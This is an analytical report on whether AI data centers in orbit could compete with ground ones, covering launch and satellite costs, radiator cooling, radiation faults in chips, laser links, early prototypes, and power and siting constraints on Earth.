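By far the most favorable estimate for orbit comes from Starcloud, a startup that wants to build orbital data centers. In *Why we should train AI in space*, Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024) compared the cost of running a 40-megawatt cluster in orbit and on the ground for ten years. Counting only the costs that differ between the two, they estimated $8.2 million in orbit and $167 million on the ground. Electricity makes up $140 million of the ground cost, at a reasonable price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

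Their costs for orbit are much harder to believe. They assume that one rocket could launch the whole 40-megawatt data center for $5 million. At the $30 per kilogram they use elsewhere, $5 million would launch about 170 tons, so the data center could weigh only about 4 kilograms per kilowatt. Musk's goal is 10 kilograms per kilowatt. At AI1's stated weight, the data center would weigh about 560 tons, and launching it at $200 per kilogram would cost $112 million.

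The paper also prices solar power from bare silicon cells at 3 cents per watt. It assumes that the satellite's body costs about as much as a building on Earth, which removes the largest cost in orbit after launch. It also assumes that the hardware lasts ten years, which halves the launch bill compared with a satellite that lasts five.

Feilden and colleagues leave out the chips because they cost the same in both places. This is a fair way to calculate the saving, but it makes the saving look very large relative to the total cost. At Forethought's price, the chips for 40 megawatts would cost about $1 billion. If Starcloud's figures included one set of chips in each place, orbit would be about 13 percent cheaper.

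The table below shows each estimate with and without the cost of chips. A ratio below 1 means orbit is cheaper. For McCalip and Starcloud, the figures with chips use Forethought's chip price.

| Estimate | Orbit ÷ ground, with chips | Without chips | What moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, today | 3.6 | about 12 | Launch, then the satellite |
| BCG, today | 2.5 to 3 | not given | Launch and weight, then failures |
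| McCalip | about 1.8 | 3.2 | Launch and satellite cost |
| Bain & Company, today | 1.5 | not given | Launch |
| Forethought, launch at $250/kg | 1.3 | 1.9 | Launch |
| Forethought, launch at $100/kg | 0.9 | 0.8 | Launch |
| Feilden and colleagues | about 0.9 | 0.05 | Weight and launch |

### The satellite may matter as much as the rocket

Forethought's figures seem to support Bezos's focus on launch. Forethought estimates that a one-gigawatt data center connected to the grid costs $37.6 billion over five years, including chips. The same data center in orbit would cost $48.2 billion with launches at $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The two cheaper cases also assume lighter hardware.

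But cheap launches can make computing in orbit cost less than on the ground only if the satellite is cheap too. In the SemiAnalysis model, launch accounts for $1.6 million of the $3.1 million cost. Even if launches were free, an hour of computing in orbit would cost about $5.40, more than twice as much as on the ground. Most of the remaining cost is the satellite, at about $49,000 per kilowatt.

Forethought appears to expect about $3,000 per kilowatt. This is a rough figure, worked out backwards from its three totals by assuming that its weight reductions apply to the whole satellite. Nishball and colleagues priced a satellite in 2026, while Forethought has a mass-produced one in mind. Still, the sixteenfold difference between their figures explains much of their disagreement, and nobody yet builds computing satellites in large enough numbers to settle it.

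Forethought's totals also suggest a heavy satellite, with about 80 kilograms launched per kilowatt over five years, counting replacements. If AI1 weighs 14 kilograms per kilowatt, Forethought's launch costs would fall enough that computing in orbit could cost less than on the ground even at $250 per kilogram. Forethought's assumptions about chips, however, favor orbit. It expects a fleet to lose about 9 percent of its computing power each year and adds roughly 40 percent to launch and satellite costs to compensate, but it assumes the same spending on chips in orbit as on the ground. If the operator also had to buy a fifth more chips for orbit, that would add about $5 billion. In the $100 case, orbit would then cost 7 percent more than the ground instead of 7 percent less.

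The ground costs that SpaceX would avoid give an estimate of what it could afford to spend on AI1. In the SemiAnalysis model, the building, electricity and upkeep on the ground cost 57 cents per chip per hour, or about $13,000 per kilowatt over five years. An operator in orbit avoids these costs but has to pay for nearly everything before launch, so after interest the saving is worth about $10,000 per kilowatt on launch day.

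Spare chips would use up nearly half of this. Nishball and colleagues assume 20 percent spares in orbit and up to 5 percent on the ground, a difference that costs about $4,800 per kilowatt at current chip prices. Launching AI1 at $200 per kilogram would cost another $2,800 per kilowatt. That leaves $2,400 per kilowatt to build the satellite, or about $360,000 for one AI1, including its 600 square meters of solar panels, its radiator and its laser links. At the current cost in the SemiAnalysis model, the same satellite would cost more than $7 million.

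If chip prices halved, the budget for the satellite would double to about $720,000, which would help Musk. A lower failure rate would have a similar effect, as would more expensive data centers on the ground or customers willing to pay extra to get power sooner.

### When orbit might become cheaper

Analysts disagree about how far launch prices have to fall for computing in orbit to match the cost on the ground. In March, the bank BNP Paribas put the threshold at about $300 per kilogram, SatNews (2026) reported. Forethought says about $100, and Bain says $50 to $100. Google's learning curve has prices falling only to $200 to $300 by the mid-2030s. If Forethought and Bain are right, matching ground costs before then depends on SpaceX reusing Starship quickly and cheaply enough to bring prices down faster than the curve predicts.

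In May 2026, Forethought estimated that computing in orbit could match the cost of today's data centers on the ground within three to five years (2029 to 2031) if Starship's development stayed on track. Bain expects the economics could begin to favor orbit by the mid-2030s. BCG expects computing in orbit to cost about 1.5 times as much as on the ground in a decade, or 1.1 times as much if everything goes well.

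Nishball and colleagues expect computing in orbit to cost only about 30 percent more than on the ground by the early 2030s, but don't expect parity until about 2040. They assume that launch costs will fall to about $250 per kilogram and that satellites launched from 2032 on will last ten years because robots will repair them. In what they call the "Elon Musk" case, building data centers on the ground becomes much harder and more expensive, which helps bring orbit close to parity by the early 2030s.

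None of these forecasts shows computing in orbit costing less than on the ground by February 2029, the end of the period Musk gave Patel. Forethought's earliest date is only a few months later, so Musk could be nearly right about when the costs will match. But he said orbit would be "by far the cheapest" place, and when Patel pressed him he added, "It's not even close," R&D World reported. Forethought estimates that an orbital data center would be only about 20 percent cheaper than one on the grid, even with launches at $50 per kilogram and much lighter hardware.

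SpaceX could match the cost of computing on the ground before its rivals do, partly because it launches its own satellites at cost. It also plans to make the satellites and run the computing itself. BCG points out that separate companies usually do these three jobs, and each takes a profit. SpaceX would still have to make satellites very cheaply.

The forecasts also assume that a kilowatt of chips is equally useful in orbit and on the ground. That may be roughly true for answering users' questions, if one satellite can hold the whole model, but it is far from true for training. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* describes a hypothetical gigawatt fleet of 8,000 satellites arranged in a cube, each linked by laser to six neighbors. Half the fleet could send the other half about 10 terabytes of data a second, while the racks in a similar data center on the ground could exchange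 28,800 terabytes a second.

With such slow links, chips that have to exchange results during training would sit idle most of the time. The paper estimates, very roughly, that training in orbit would cost more than 100 times as much as on the ground. Much faster lasers, like those Google proposes for Project Suncatcher, would make the gap much smaller. Even so, the paper calls ten years an optimistic timeline for making it affordable to train the largest models in orbit. Bezos was talking about this kind of work in Turin when he said giant training clusters would be better off in orbit.

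## Whether AI chips can be cooled and kept working in orbit

The cost estimates assume that chips in orbit will run at close to full power for about five years. Nobody has yet kept a full rack of AI chips running in space, so engineers have to rely on calculations, ground tests and a few small satellites.

### Cooling without air

The vacuum around a satellite is a poor coolant because it has almost no air to carry heat away. A thermos flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason, with a near-vacuum between its walls. The cold of space helps only because a panel radiating heat toward the dark sky gets almost none back.

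That leaves infrared radiation, and the amount a panel gives off follows the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

Power is in watts, area is in square meters, and temperature is in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates heat on a scale from 0 to 1, and a good radiator coating reaches about 0.9.

The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so running it modestly hotter sheds much more heat. One face of a panel sheds about 380 watts per square meter at 20 °C and about 680 at 67 °C. Engineers can therefore make a radiator smaller by running it hotter, but the chips limit how hot it can run. AI chips generally have to stay below about 100 °C, and because heat flows from hot to cold, the liquid that cools them has to be cooler than the chips, and the radiator has to be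 cooler than the liquid.

SpaceX's AI1 satellite would have up to 110 square meters of radiator to shed 150 kilowatts at peak, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). If the panel measures 110 square meters and both faces radiate, the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives a surface temperature of about 67 °C. If the total radiating surface is only 110 square meters, the temperature is about 131 °C. A radiator that hot could not cool the chips without a heat pump, which would need power and add weight.

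Musk's figure of 1,400 watts per square meter very probably refers to the area of SpaceX's panel, though the published specifications don't confirm this. His design radiates from both faces, so the panel could shed that much heat at 69 °C, while a single face would have to reach 134 °C to shed the same heat.

These temperatures don't account for heat the radiator absorbs from its surroundings. It absorbs little sunlight because its edge faces the sun, but it does absorb infrared from the Earth. By a rough estimate, this would make the radiator 5 to 10 degrees hotter, depending on which way it faces.

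At the average load of 120 kilowatts, the radiator would run at about 48 °C before counting heat from the Earth. That is comfortable, since Nvidia designs its newest racks on Earth for cooling water entering at up to 45 °C. At peak load the margin is thinner, and the chips would probably run hotter than on Earth. SpaceX may have decided it wanted a larger margin. In October, Kiplinger's *The Companies Placing Bets on Putting Data Centers in Space* reported a radiator of 1,800 square feet, or 167 square meters, on a somewhat larger satellite. If the peak is still 150 kilowatts, a two-sided radiator of that size would run at only 33 °C.

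So cooling does not make orbital data centers impossible. Even the larger radiator has less than a third of the area of AI1's 600 square meters of solar panels. The difficulties are weight and reliability. A gigawatt would require nearly 6,700 satellites, and at 110 square meters per satellite, their radiators would cover about 0.7 square kilometers.

Reliability is harder to calculate. The International Space Station's main cooling system pumps ammonia through its radiators and can shed about 70 kilowatts of heat, roughly half of what AI1 needs to shed. It has worked for many years, but astronauts have had to go outside to replace failed pumps. AI1 will have no astronauts, so SpaceX plans to include spare pumping loops.

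Musk has complained of a "bizarre debate about radiators in space" and pointed to SpaceX's 10,000 satellites as proof that it knows how to shed heat, Kiplinger reported. Most of those satellites handle far less power than AI1. The more powerful V3 Starlinks are a closer comparison, but SpaceX launched the first of them only in September.

### What radiation does to a chip

Fast protons and other particles constantly pass through satellites, even in low orbits where the Earth's magnetic field turns many of them away. Over the years they leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which gradually degrades the chip. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. A single particle can also flip a bit, turning a 0 into a 1. The chip usually survives, but the program may crash or carry on with a wrong number.

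Spacecraft makers have often used radiation-hardened chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* rules these out for affordable AI computing because they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind. Starlink satellites use some hardened chips, but SpaceX will fly Nvidia hardware on its first computing satellites. TechSpot reports that SpaceX expects later computing satellites to use hardened chips from Terafab, its planned factory.

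Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether an ordinary AI chip could withstand radiation in orbit. They took a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI chips, and its host server to the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory in Davis, California. They aimed a beam of protons at the chip while it ran memory tests, calculation tests and a transformer, the kind of model behind chatbots. The beam had an energy of 67 million electronvolts and was 8 centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of memory beside it. The team fired from below because a large heat sink on top would have blocked the protons.

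A chip shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum would receive about 150 rads a year in a sun-synchronous orbit, or 750 rads in five years. In tests, the memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose the team tried and equal to 100 years in orbit. Only one chip received that dose, but the margin is large enough that slow radiation damage looks like a minor worry.

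Flipped bits are more of a problem. The table shows the dose that caused one fault on average, and how often that fault would occur at 150 rads a year.

| Fault | Rads per fault | Expected rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning, per chip | 17 | about 9 a year |
| Memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 | 3 or 4 a year |
| Host server crash caused by its memory | 400 | one every 2.7 years |
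| Host server crash caused by its processor | 450 | one every 3 years |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 | one every 33 years |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip answering one question a second would make a silent error in about one of every 3 million answers. Few users would notice, because chatbots give wrong answers far more often for other reasons. A satellite with 72 such chips would produce nearly two silent errors a day.

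The real error rate may be higher. Google later repeated some of the tests because the original setup had shielded the chips more than the satellites would, according to *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket* (Maxwell, 2026). The article reports roughly one error per million operations, three times the earlier rate. The new tests might explain the difference, or someone may have rounded the number.

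The tests also used only protons. Cosmic rays include heavier nuclei, which are rarer but deposit much more energy in a chip, and some can destroy a circuit. The results don't apply directly to Nvidia's chips either. Each generation of chips used to be less sensitive to single particles because its transistors were smaller, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that this trend stops at the most advanced manufacturing processes.

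Aluminum shielding ten millimeters thick weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a box of it around a compact rack might weigh 100 kilograms, about 5 percent of AI1's stated weight. The satellite's frame and the rack's own metal would provide some of the shielding.

The parts around an AI chip may need as much attention as the chip. In Google's tests, the host server crashed much more often than the TPU did. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, fired protons at a much smaller AI processor while it classified images. They recorded outages and silently corrupted outputs. All nine faults began when the beam was wide enough to also hit the memory and other circuits on the board, rather than when a narrower beam was centered on the main chip.

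Software can catch many of these faults. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining memory that corrects its own errors, duplicate runs of the most important calculations, saved copies of work in progress and checks on the final output. It suggests hardened chips only for the functions that need them most. A satellite could steer with a hardened chip and answer questions with an ordinary one. Duplicate runs use computing power, though, so an operator would have to limit them.

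### Repair, replacement and old chips

When a TPU fails on the ground, a technician replaces it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this impractical in orbit and say the simplest solution is to launch spares. SemiAnalysis's model includes 20 percent extra chips to cover these early failures.

Testing the chips on the ground first, as Musk plans, should screen out those with manufacturing defects. But the chips that pass must still survive a launch that shakes them hard enough to loosen connections, followed by years of radiation and heat. Forethought assumes that a fleet loses about 9 percent of its computing power a year. A satellite that lost chips at that rate would have about 45 of its 72 left after five years.

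A satellite can keep working with dead chips if its designers have planned for it. The software has to route work around them, and operators have to replace any model that needs all 72 chips with a smaller one. The failure of a shared part, such as a coolant pump or the power supply, could do much more harm than the loss of a few chips.

Five years is also about how long Kiplinger expects the chips to last before they need replacing, and it warns that harsh conditions could shorten that. A satellite's chips can't be replaced in orbit as they can in a data center on the ground, so the operator has to replace the whole satellite, even if its solar panels, radiator and lasers still work. SpaceX has made AI1's computing section interchangeable so that it can put newer chips in the next satellites it builds, but it can't upgrade those already in orbit this way.

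Old chips are slightly less of a problem in space, because their power is free once the satellite is up. A data center owner on Earth may scrap a working chip to free up electricity for a better one, but a satellite operator might as well run the old chip until it breaks, as long as its answers earn more than it costs to control the satellite.

### Moving the data

Training a large model needs much faster links than satellites have today. In Google's clusters on the ground, each chip can exchange hundreds of gigabits a second with the others. Current satellite laser links carry between 1 and 100 gigabits a second, and all the chips on a satellite would have to share them.

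A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, takes up two terabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes. In one common training method, groups of chips work on different examples and then combine their corrections to all the parameters, often every few seconds. Sending two terabytes takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit link, but less than two seconds at 10 terabits a second, the speed Agüera y Arcas and colleagues aim for.

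They would reach that speed by sending many colors of infrared light through the same telescope, each carrying its own stream of data. Data centers already do this in optical fiber. The equipment needs hundreds of times more light than a long-range satellite link receives, and a laser beam spreads out as it travels, so the satellites have to fly close together. Satellites about a kilometer apart or less could also use several separate beams side by side.

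Their example is a cluster of 81 satellites orbiting 650 kilometers above the Earth, all within a kilometer of the cluster's center. The distance between neighbors would vary from about 100 to 200 meters as they circled the planet. Gravity would mostly hold the pattern, because the satellites all follow natural orbits with the same period. By their simplified calculation, a satellite a kilometer from the center would need to change its speed by less than 3 meters per second a year to correct for the Earth's bulge, which takes very little fuel.

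In the laboratory, the team used off-the-shelf equipment to send 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short gap. That is eight times faster than the best satellite links but still far below 10 terabits. The test doesn't show that two moving satellites can keep such a link aligned, or that 81 of them can fly so close together for years, and nobody has yet flown a formation that large and close together.

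Wires would avoid the problem. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes one long satellite made of panels that each combine solar cells, chips and a radiator. Copper cables half a meter long would connect neighboring panels at 800 gigabits a second. The design is for inference. Such a long satellite would also bring its own engineering problems.

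Inference that produces text needs little bandwidth to the ground. A satellite producing a million words a second, at six bytes a word, would need to send down about 48 megabits a second, or one two-thousandth of what a 100-gigabit laser can carry. Pictures and video need much more. NASA's TBIRD experiment sent 200 gigabits a second from orbit to the ground by laser in 2023, but turbulent air disturbs the beam and clouds can block it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues would use radio for a pilot project.

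Many small, separate jobs therefore suit orbit much better than training one large model. A satellite that can hold the whole model can answer questions without exchanging data with other satellites. If it fails, the operator can send the next question to another satellite. A flipped bit spoils at most one answer or conversation.

During training, an error on one chip can affect the whole job. At the rates Google measured, 10,000 chips would produce a silent error about every six minutes and a detected memory error about every 15 minutes. A silent error can corrupt the model updates that all the chips share, and a detected one can stop the job until the software restarts it from a saved copy. Data centers on Earth deal with both kinds of error too, so the problem may be solvable, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study.

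Processing images on Earth-observation satellites is another small job for chips in orbit. The European Space Agency's Φsat-2 already picks out images that clouds have spoiled, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). Processing data on board can also get urgent results, such as flood maps, to the ground sooner. This could be useful even at a high price per chip, but it needs far less computing than the world's chatbots.

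### What has flown

Three projects have done the most to test AI computing in orbit, and all of them are tiny.

| Project | First launch | Computing hardware | Work | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Body, China | May 2025 | 12 satellites, each with up to 744 trillion operations a second | Processing data gathered in space | Demonstration, arguably first purpose-built satellite |
| Starcloud-1, US | November 2025 | One Nvidia H100 | Ran Gemma and trained a very small model | Demonstration |
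| Google's prototype, US | October 2026 | Four TPUs, one running at a time | Ran Gemma 4 | Demonstration |

The Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, a planned network of about 2,800. Each satellite can run an AI model with 8 billion parameters, and lasers link them at up to 100 gigabits a second. China therefore has a good claim to have passed the second milestone two years before SpaceX hopes to. But each satellite has less than half the computing power of a single H100, and the network is mainly meant to process data in space rather than take over work from data centers on the ground.

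Starcloud, the startup that predicted a twentyfold saving, launched one H100, an Nvidia chip that data centers use by the thousand. By December 2025 the company had used it to run Gemma, a small language model from Google, and to train an even smaller one on the works of Shakespeare. This showed that a standard Nvidia chip can survive launch and do useful calculations in orbit. Training worked because the model fitted on one chip, so the test provided no evidence about the links between chips that large models need.

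Starcloud raised $250 million in August 2026, on top of the $170 million it had raised in March (Sunil, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250 million for orbital data centers*). It also plans to send a computing payload to lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

Google's prototype for Project Suncatcher launched on October 1, 2026, on a SpaceX Falcon 9. To get to orbit sooner, Google put its chips in a ready-made, refrigerator-sized satellite from Planet Labs. After about three weeks of checks, engineers asked the Gemma 4 model on board for a haiku, and it returned one. Beals (2026), in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called it the first AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit. The claim is accurate because it is limited to TPUs. Starcloud had run a language model on an Nvidia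 chip in orbit almost a year earlier.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* that the satellite generates at most 1 kilowatt, so it can run only one of its four chips at a time, for about 20 minutes. Earlier coverage put the limit at 15 minutes and attributed it to heat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* that the chips then have to shut down to cool off. Both power and heat may limit the run time, because Planet did not build the satellite for this work. Its heat pipes and layers of conductive material carry heat to a small radiator, which is very different from AI1's pumped liquid system. Running Gemma 4 on this satellite is therefore weak evidence about whether a full rack could run day and night.

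The satellite's more useful results should come from about a year of tests on how well the chips withstand heat and radiation. These will show whether the error rates from Davis hold in orbit. If the chips do well, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them.

SpaceX and Nvidia are attempting something much bigger. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, an orbital version of its Vera Rubin rack that it designed with SpaceX. It holds 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. Nvidia aims to make it a third as heavy and a third as large as the ground version, partly by replacing internal cables with a circuit board. Ground racks of this kind weigh well over a ton, so the orbital one might weigh half a ton. That would leave about three quarters of AI1's stated weight for the panels, radiator, shielding and everything else,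 which makes SpaceX's figure somewhat easier to believe.

Nvidia intends Kyber Galaxy for inference and for processing satellite data, and its announcement doesn't mention training large models. The company projects a peak of 3.6 exaflops per satellite (3.6 billion billion calculations a second) in a low-precision format. GeekRadar points out that Nvidia has published no result for sustained performance. A satellite with plenty of electricity may still have to slow its chips if the radiator can't remove heat fast enough. Nvidia is aiming for a launch in 2027. SpaceX could then find out within days whether the radiator can cool a full rack, but finding out how long the chips last would take years.

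## Whether power and building sites on Earth are running short

If a data center in orbit costs more than one on the ground, customers need a reason to pay extra. Musk thinks a shortage of electricity on Earth will give them one. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has also warned that the industry is "running out of electricity," Goldman reports. Bezos assumes that companies can buy the power they need on the ground, so data centers in orbit would have to be cheaper to win customers. A company can nearly always get electricity if it waits long enough or pays enough, so the two men disagree about how long the wait is and how much it costs to avoid it.

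### How much power data centers need

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. The IEA found that electricity use by AI data centers alone grew 50 percent, and it projected that all data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. In November, its annual outlook put the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). To reach that level, use would have to grow by about 100 terawatt-hours each year, equivalent to 12 gigawatts running day and night.

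The world as a whole can supply the additional electricity data centers will need. The IEA expects global electricity use to grow by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year through 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, and data centers would account for less than a tenth of that growth.

Data centers' demand for power is concentrated in a few places. Semafor reports that they should account for about half of the growth in American demand this decade. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand. Companies won't build every planned data center, but according to a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), those planned in some of the main growth markets would together need more power than everyone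 there now uses at peak.

Musk expects a much bigger AI industry than the IEA does. If chipmakers produced the 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year that he expects, each year's chips would add nearly 900 terawatt-hours to annual electricity use, about 80 percent of all the growth the IEA forecasts. So the Earth has enough power for the industry the IEA expects, but nowhere near enough for Musk's unless countries build power plants much faster.

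### Slow grids and unwilling neighbors

A company can build a data center faster than a utility can build the lines and substations to serve it. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, on a timeline that runs to six years.

More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That number overstates the shortage because it includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries that are waiting to supply power. The agency thinks grids could take on up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects fairly soon, with more flexible rules and equipment that gets more out of existing lines. For example, a data center that agrees to cut its use when the grid is strained could connect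 before the utility has built enough lines to meet peak demand.

Prices also suggest that a lack of power lines is a bigger problem than a lack of power plants. The average American wholesale price in the second quarter of 2026 was about the same as a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). A general shortage of electricity would have pushed it up. In California, the price was below zero in about 20 percent of hours in the first half of the year, because the grid had more power than it could use or store. These prices don't help a company that can't get a grid connection.

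Finding a site has become harder too. In a Fox News survey, 71 percent of registered voters opposed building an AI data center in their area, according to The News International's *Amazon CEO points to Netflix as data centre backlash grows* (2026). Local governments were reportedly considering more than 100 moratoriums by October. In August, Amazon dropped plans for a 2.4-million-square-foot data center in Calvert County, Maryland, after residents objected. Two weeks later, the county stopped all new data center projects for six months.

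Uko (2026), in *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead*, reports Amazon's estimate of $68 billion in blocked projects. Amazon is campaigning against such bans and has reason to choose a large number, but this one is modest compared with the industry's spending. Large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise 75 percent in 2026, to more than $700 billion. The blocked projects would be about a tenth of the 2026 total.

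Developers have not run out of empty land either. Of 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf. Cities offer workers, fiber and existing power lines, but they also have many residents who may object. If local bans spread, companies can move to more remote places, where they may have to supply their own power.

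### Power without the grid

Many American developers already plan to build gas power plants at their data centers. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of these proposed plants in the United States, and satellite images show that about a fifth of the projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA estimates that on-site gas could power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

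Gas is a difficult substitute for a grid connection. An AI data center's demand can swing by more than half of its capacity within a second, and the plant has to keep running when a turbine fails. The IEA calculates that a reliable plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center uses. Turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and the agency doubts that on-site plants are necessarily faster to build in large numbers. Musk is therefore right that turbines are scarce. But even 15 gigawatts is far more than orbit could supply by 2030, since the Starship launches that regulators have approved could carry only about a gigawatt of AI1 satellites a year.

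Solar panels with batteries avoid the wait for turbines. In the February interview, Patel assumed that panels on the ground average a quarter of their peak output. At that rate, a gigawatt of steady power takes four gigawatts of panels, on about 35 square miles of land, and perhaps 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the hours without strong sun. If the panels cost $1 per watt installed and the batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour, the total is $7.2 billion, or $7,200 per kilowatt, plus the cost of some backup generators for cloudy weeks. SemiAnalysis estimates that a satellite and its launch now cost about $100,000 per kilowatt.

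The difference is so large that the result would hold even if the assumed prices were badly wrong. Musk's objections were about permits and tariffs, and a developer who can't get a permit can't build at any price. Yet he is also pursuing solar power on the ground. Fortune reports that Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of Chinese solar equipment, with the goal of adding 100 gigawatts of solar capacity in the United States. At Patel's figure of 25 percent, that capacity would produce an average of 25 gigawatts, equal to about two years of growth in power demand from all the world's data centers. Battery projects are getting bigger too. According to the IEA, a data center operator recently signed up for one four times larger than the previous record.

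### Is electricity output flat outside China?

Electricity output outside China is growing faster than Musk suggested. In Patel's transcript, he calls it "more or less flat," with "maybe a slight increase." According to the IEA, world electricity demand grew 3 percent in 2025 and will grow 3.6 percent in 2026, while China's grew 5.2 percent in 2025 and will grow 5.5 percent in 2026. China uses a little over a third of the world's electricity, so demand in the rest of the world grew by about 1.8 percent in 2025 and should grow by about 2.5 percent in 2026. The 2026 increase would be more than 400 terawatt-hours, over four times what data centers add worldwide in a year. Power plants have to produce what customers use, so output grows at nearly the same rate as demand.

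Growth in electricity demand varies widely by country. The IEA expects India's demand to rise 7 percent in 2026, after rising only 1.6 percent in a cool 2025. American demand should grow by close to 2 percent a year through 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. Musk's description best fits the European Union, where demand is growing again but won't return to its 2021 level before 2028.

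His claim that chips multiply faster than power plants is better supported. Kauf expects AI data centers to triple their electricity use by 2030 and other data centers to use 40 percent more. Together with the IEA's totals, this implies that AI data centers used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025. If their use kept growing at 50 percent a year, they would add about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030 alone, nearly 40 percent of the growth the IEA expects worldwide. Slow growth in supply is enough while the industry is still small, but it wouldn't remain enough for many more years if demand grew at that pace.

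### What an earlier start is worth

SemiAnalysis estimates that a chip on the ground costs $2.37 an hour to own and run. If it rents for $3 an hour, it earns about $2,200 a month. The building, electricity and upkeep take about $400 of that, leaving $1,800 a month, or $21,000 a year. If the owner has already bought the chip, and it will be obsolete in five years whether it runs or not, a year without power costs the owner $21,000.

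Owning and running the chip on the ground for five years costs about $104,000. To start a year earlier, the owner could therefore afford to pay about 20 percent more than that. The more a chip earns, the larger the premium:

| Chip earns per hour | Per month | Value of starting a year earlier | Share of five-year cost on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $2,200 | $21,000 | 20% |
| $6 | $4,400 | $48,000 | 46% |
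| $10 | $7,300 | $83,000 | 80% |

A company that hasn't bought its chips yet loses much less by waiting. At a rental price of $3 an hour, it misses only the profit left after paying for the chip, about $5,500 a year. Amazon is closer to this case because it buys servers a few months before it needs them. An AI laboratory that thinks it would lose the lead if it were delayed by a year might value its chips at far more than the rental price.

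At today's costs, none of these premiums comes close to covering the extra expense of orbit. SemiAnalysis estimates that computing in orbit costs 3.6 times as much as on the ground, which adds about $275,000 per chip over five years. A one-year head start would cover that only if the chip earned about $32 an hour. But SemiAnalysis expects orbit to cost only about 30 percent more than the ground by the early 2030s. A head start of a year and a half would then cover the difference for a chip earning $3 an hour, and eight months would be enough for one earning $6. A power shortage could therefore bring orbital data centers paying customers several years before they become as cheap as those on the ground.

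Customers would still compare orbit with other quick sources of power. The solar panels and batteries described above would cost about $14,000 per chip and would outlast the chip. If a company can get permission to build them, it has no reason to pay a $21,000 premium for orbit.

### Would orbit be ready sooner?

All this assumes that a company can start earlier in orbit than on the ground. For the next two years it mostly can't, because even on Musk's schedule a large fleet would not be working until 2028. Olivier de Weck, a professor of astronautics at MIT, thought in April 2026 that a 100-megawatt data center in orbit was feasible, but "certainly not in three years," according to Michigan Public's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026). He was describing a facility with 500 to 1,000 times the power of the International Space Station, and a fleet of separate satellites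 might be ready sooner. At the time, Starcloud planned to launch its second spacecraft, which would generate about 8 kilowatts, in October.

A company that faces a two-year wait for a grid connection therefore gains nothing by putting its data center in orbit. One that faces a six-year wait, until late 2032, might save a few years if SpaceX is roughly on time and has satellites that its own AI business doesn't need. But in six years the company could also get a gas turbine, build a solar farm or find a county more willing to approve a data center.

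Companies are building data centers on Earth quickly. The IEA tracks large AI data centers by satellite and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months. Data centers' electricity use grew 17 percent in 2025, an increase equal to about 8 gigawatts of continuous power. Matching that increase in orbit would take about 67,000 AI1s at their average load, or somewhat fewer, since part of the power on the ground runs cooling equipment. The approved Starship launches could carry about 6,800 AI1s a year.

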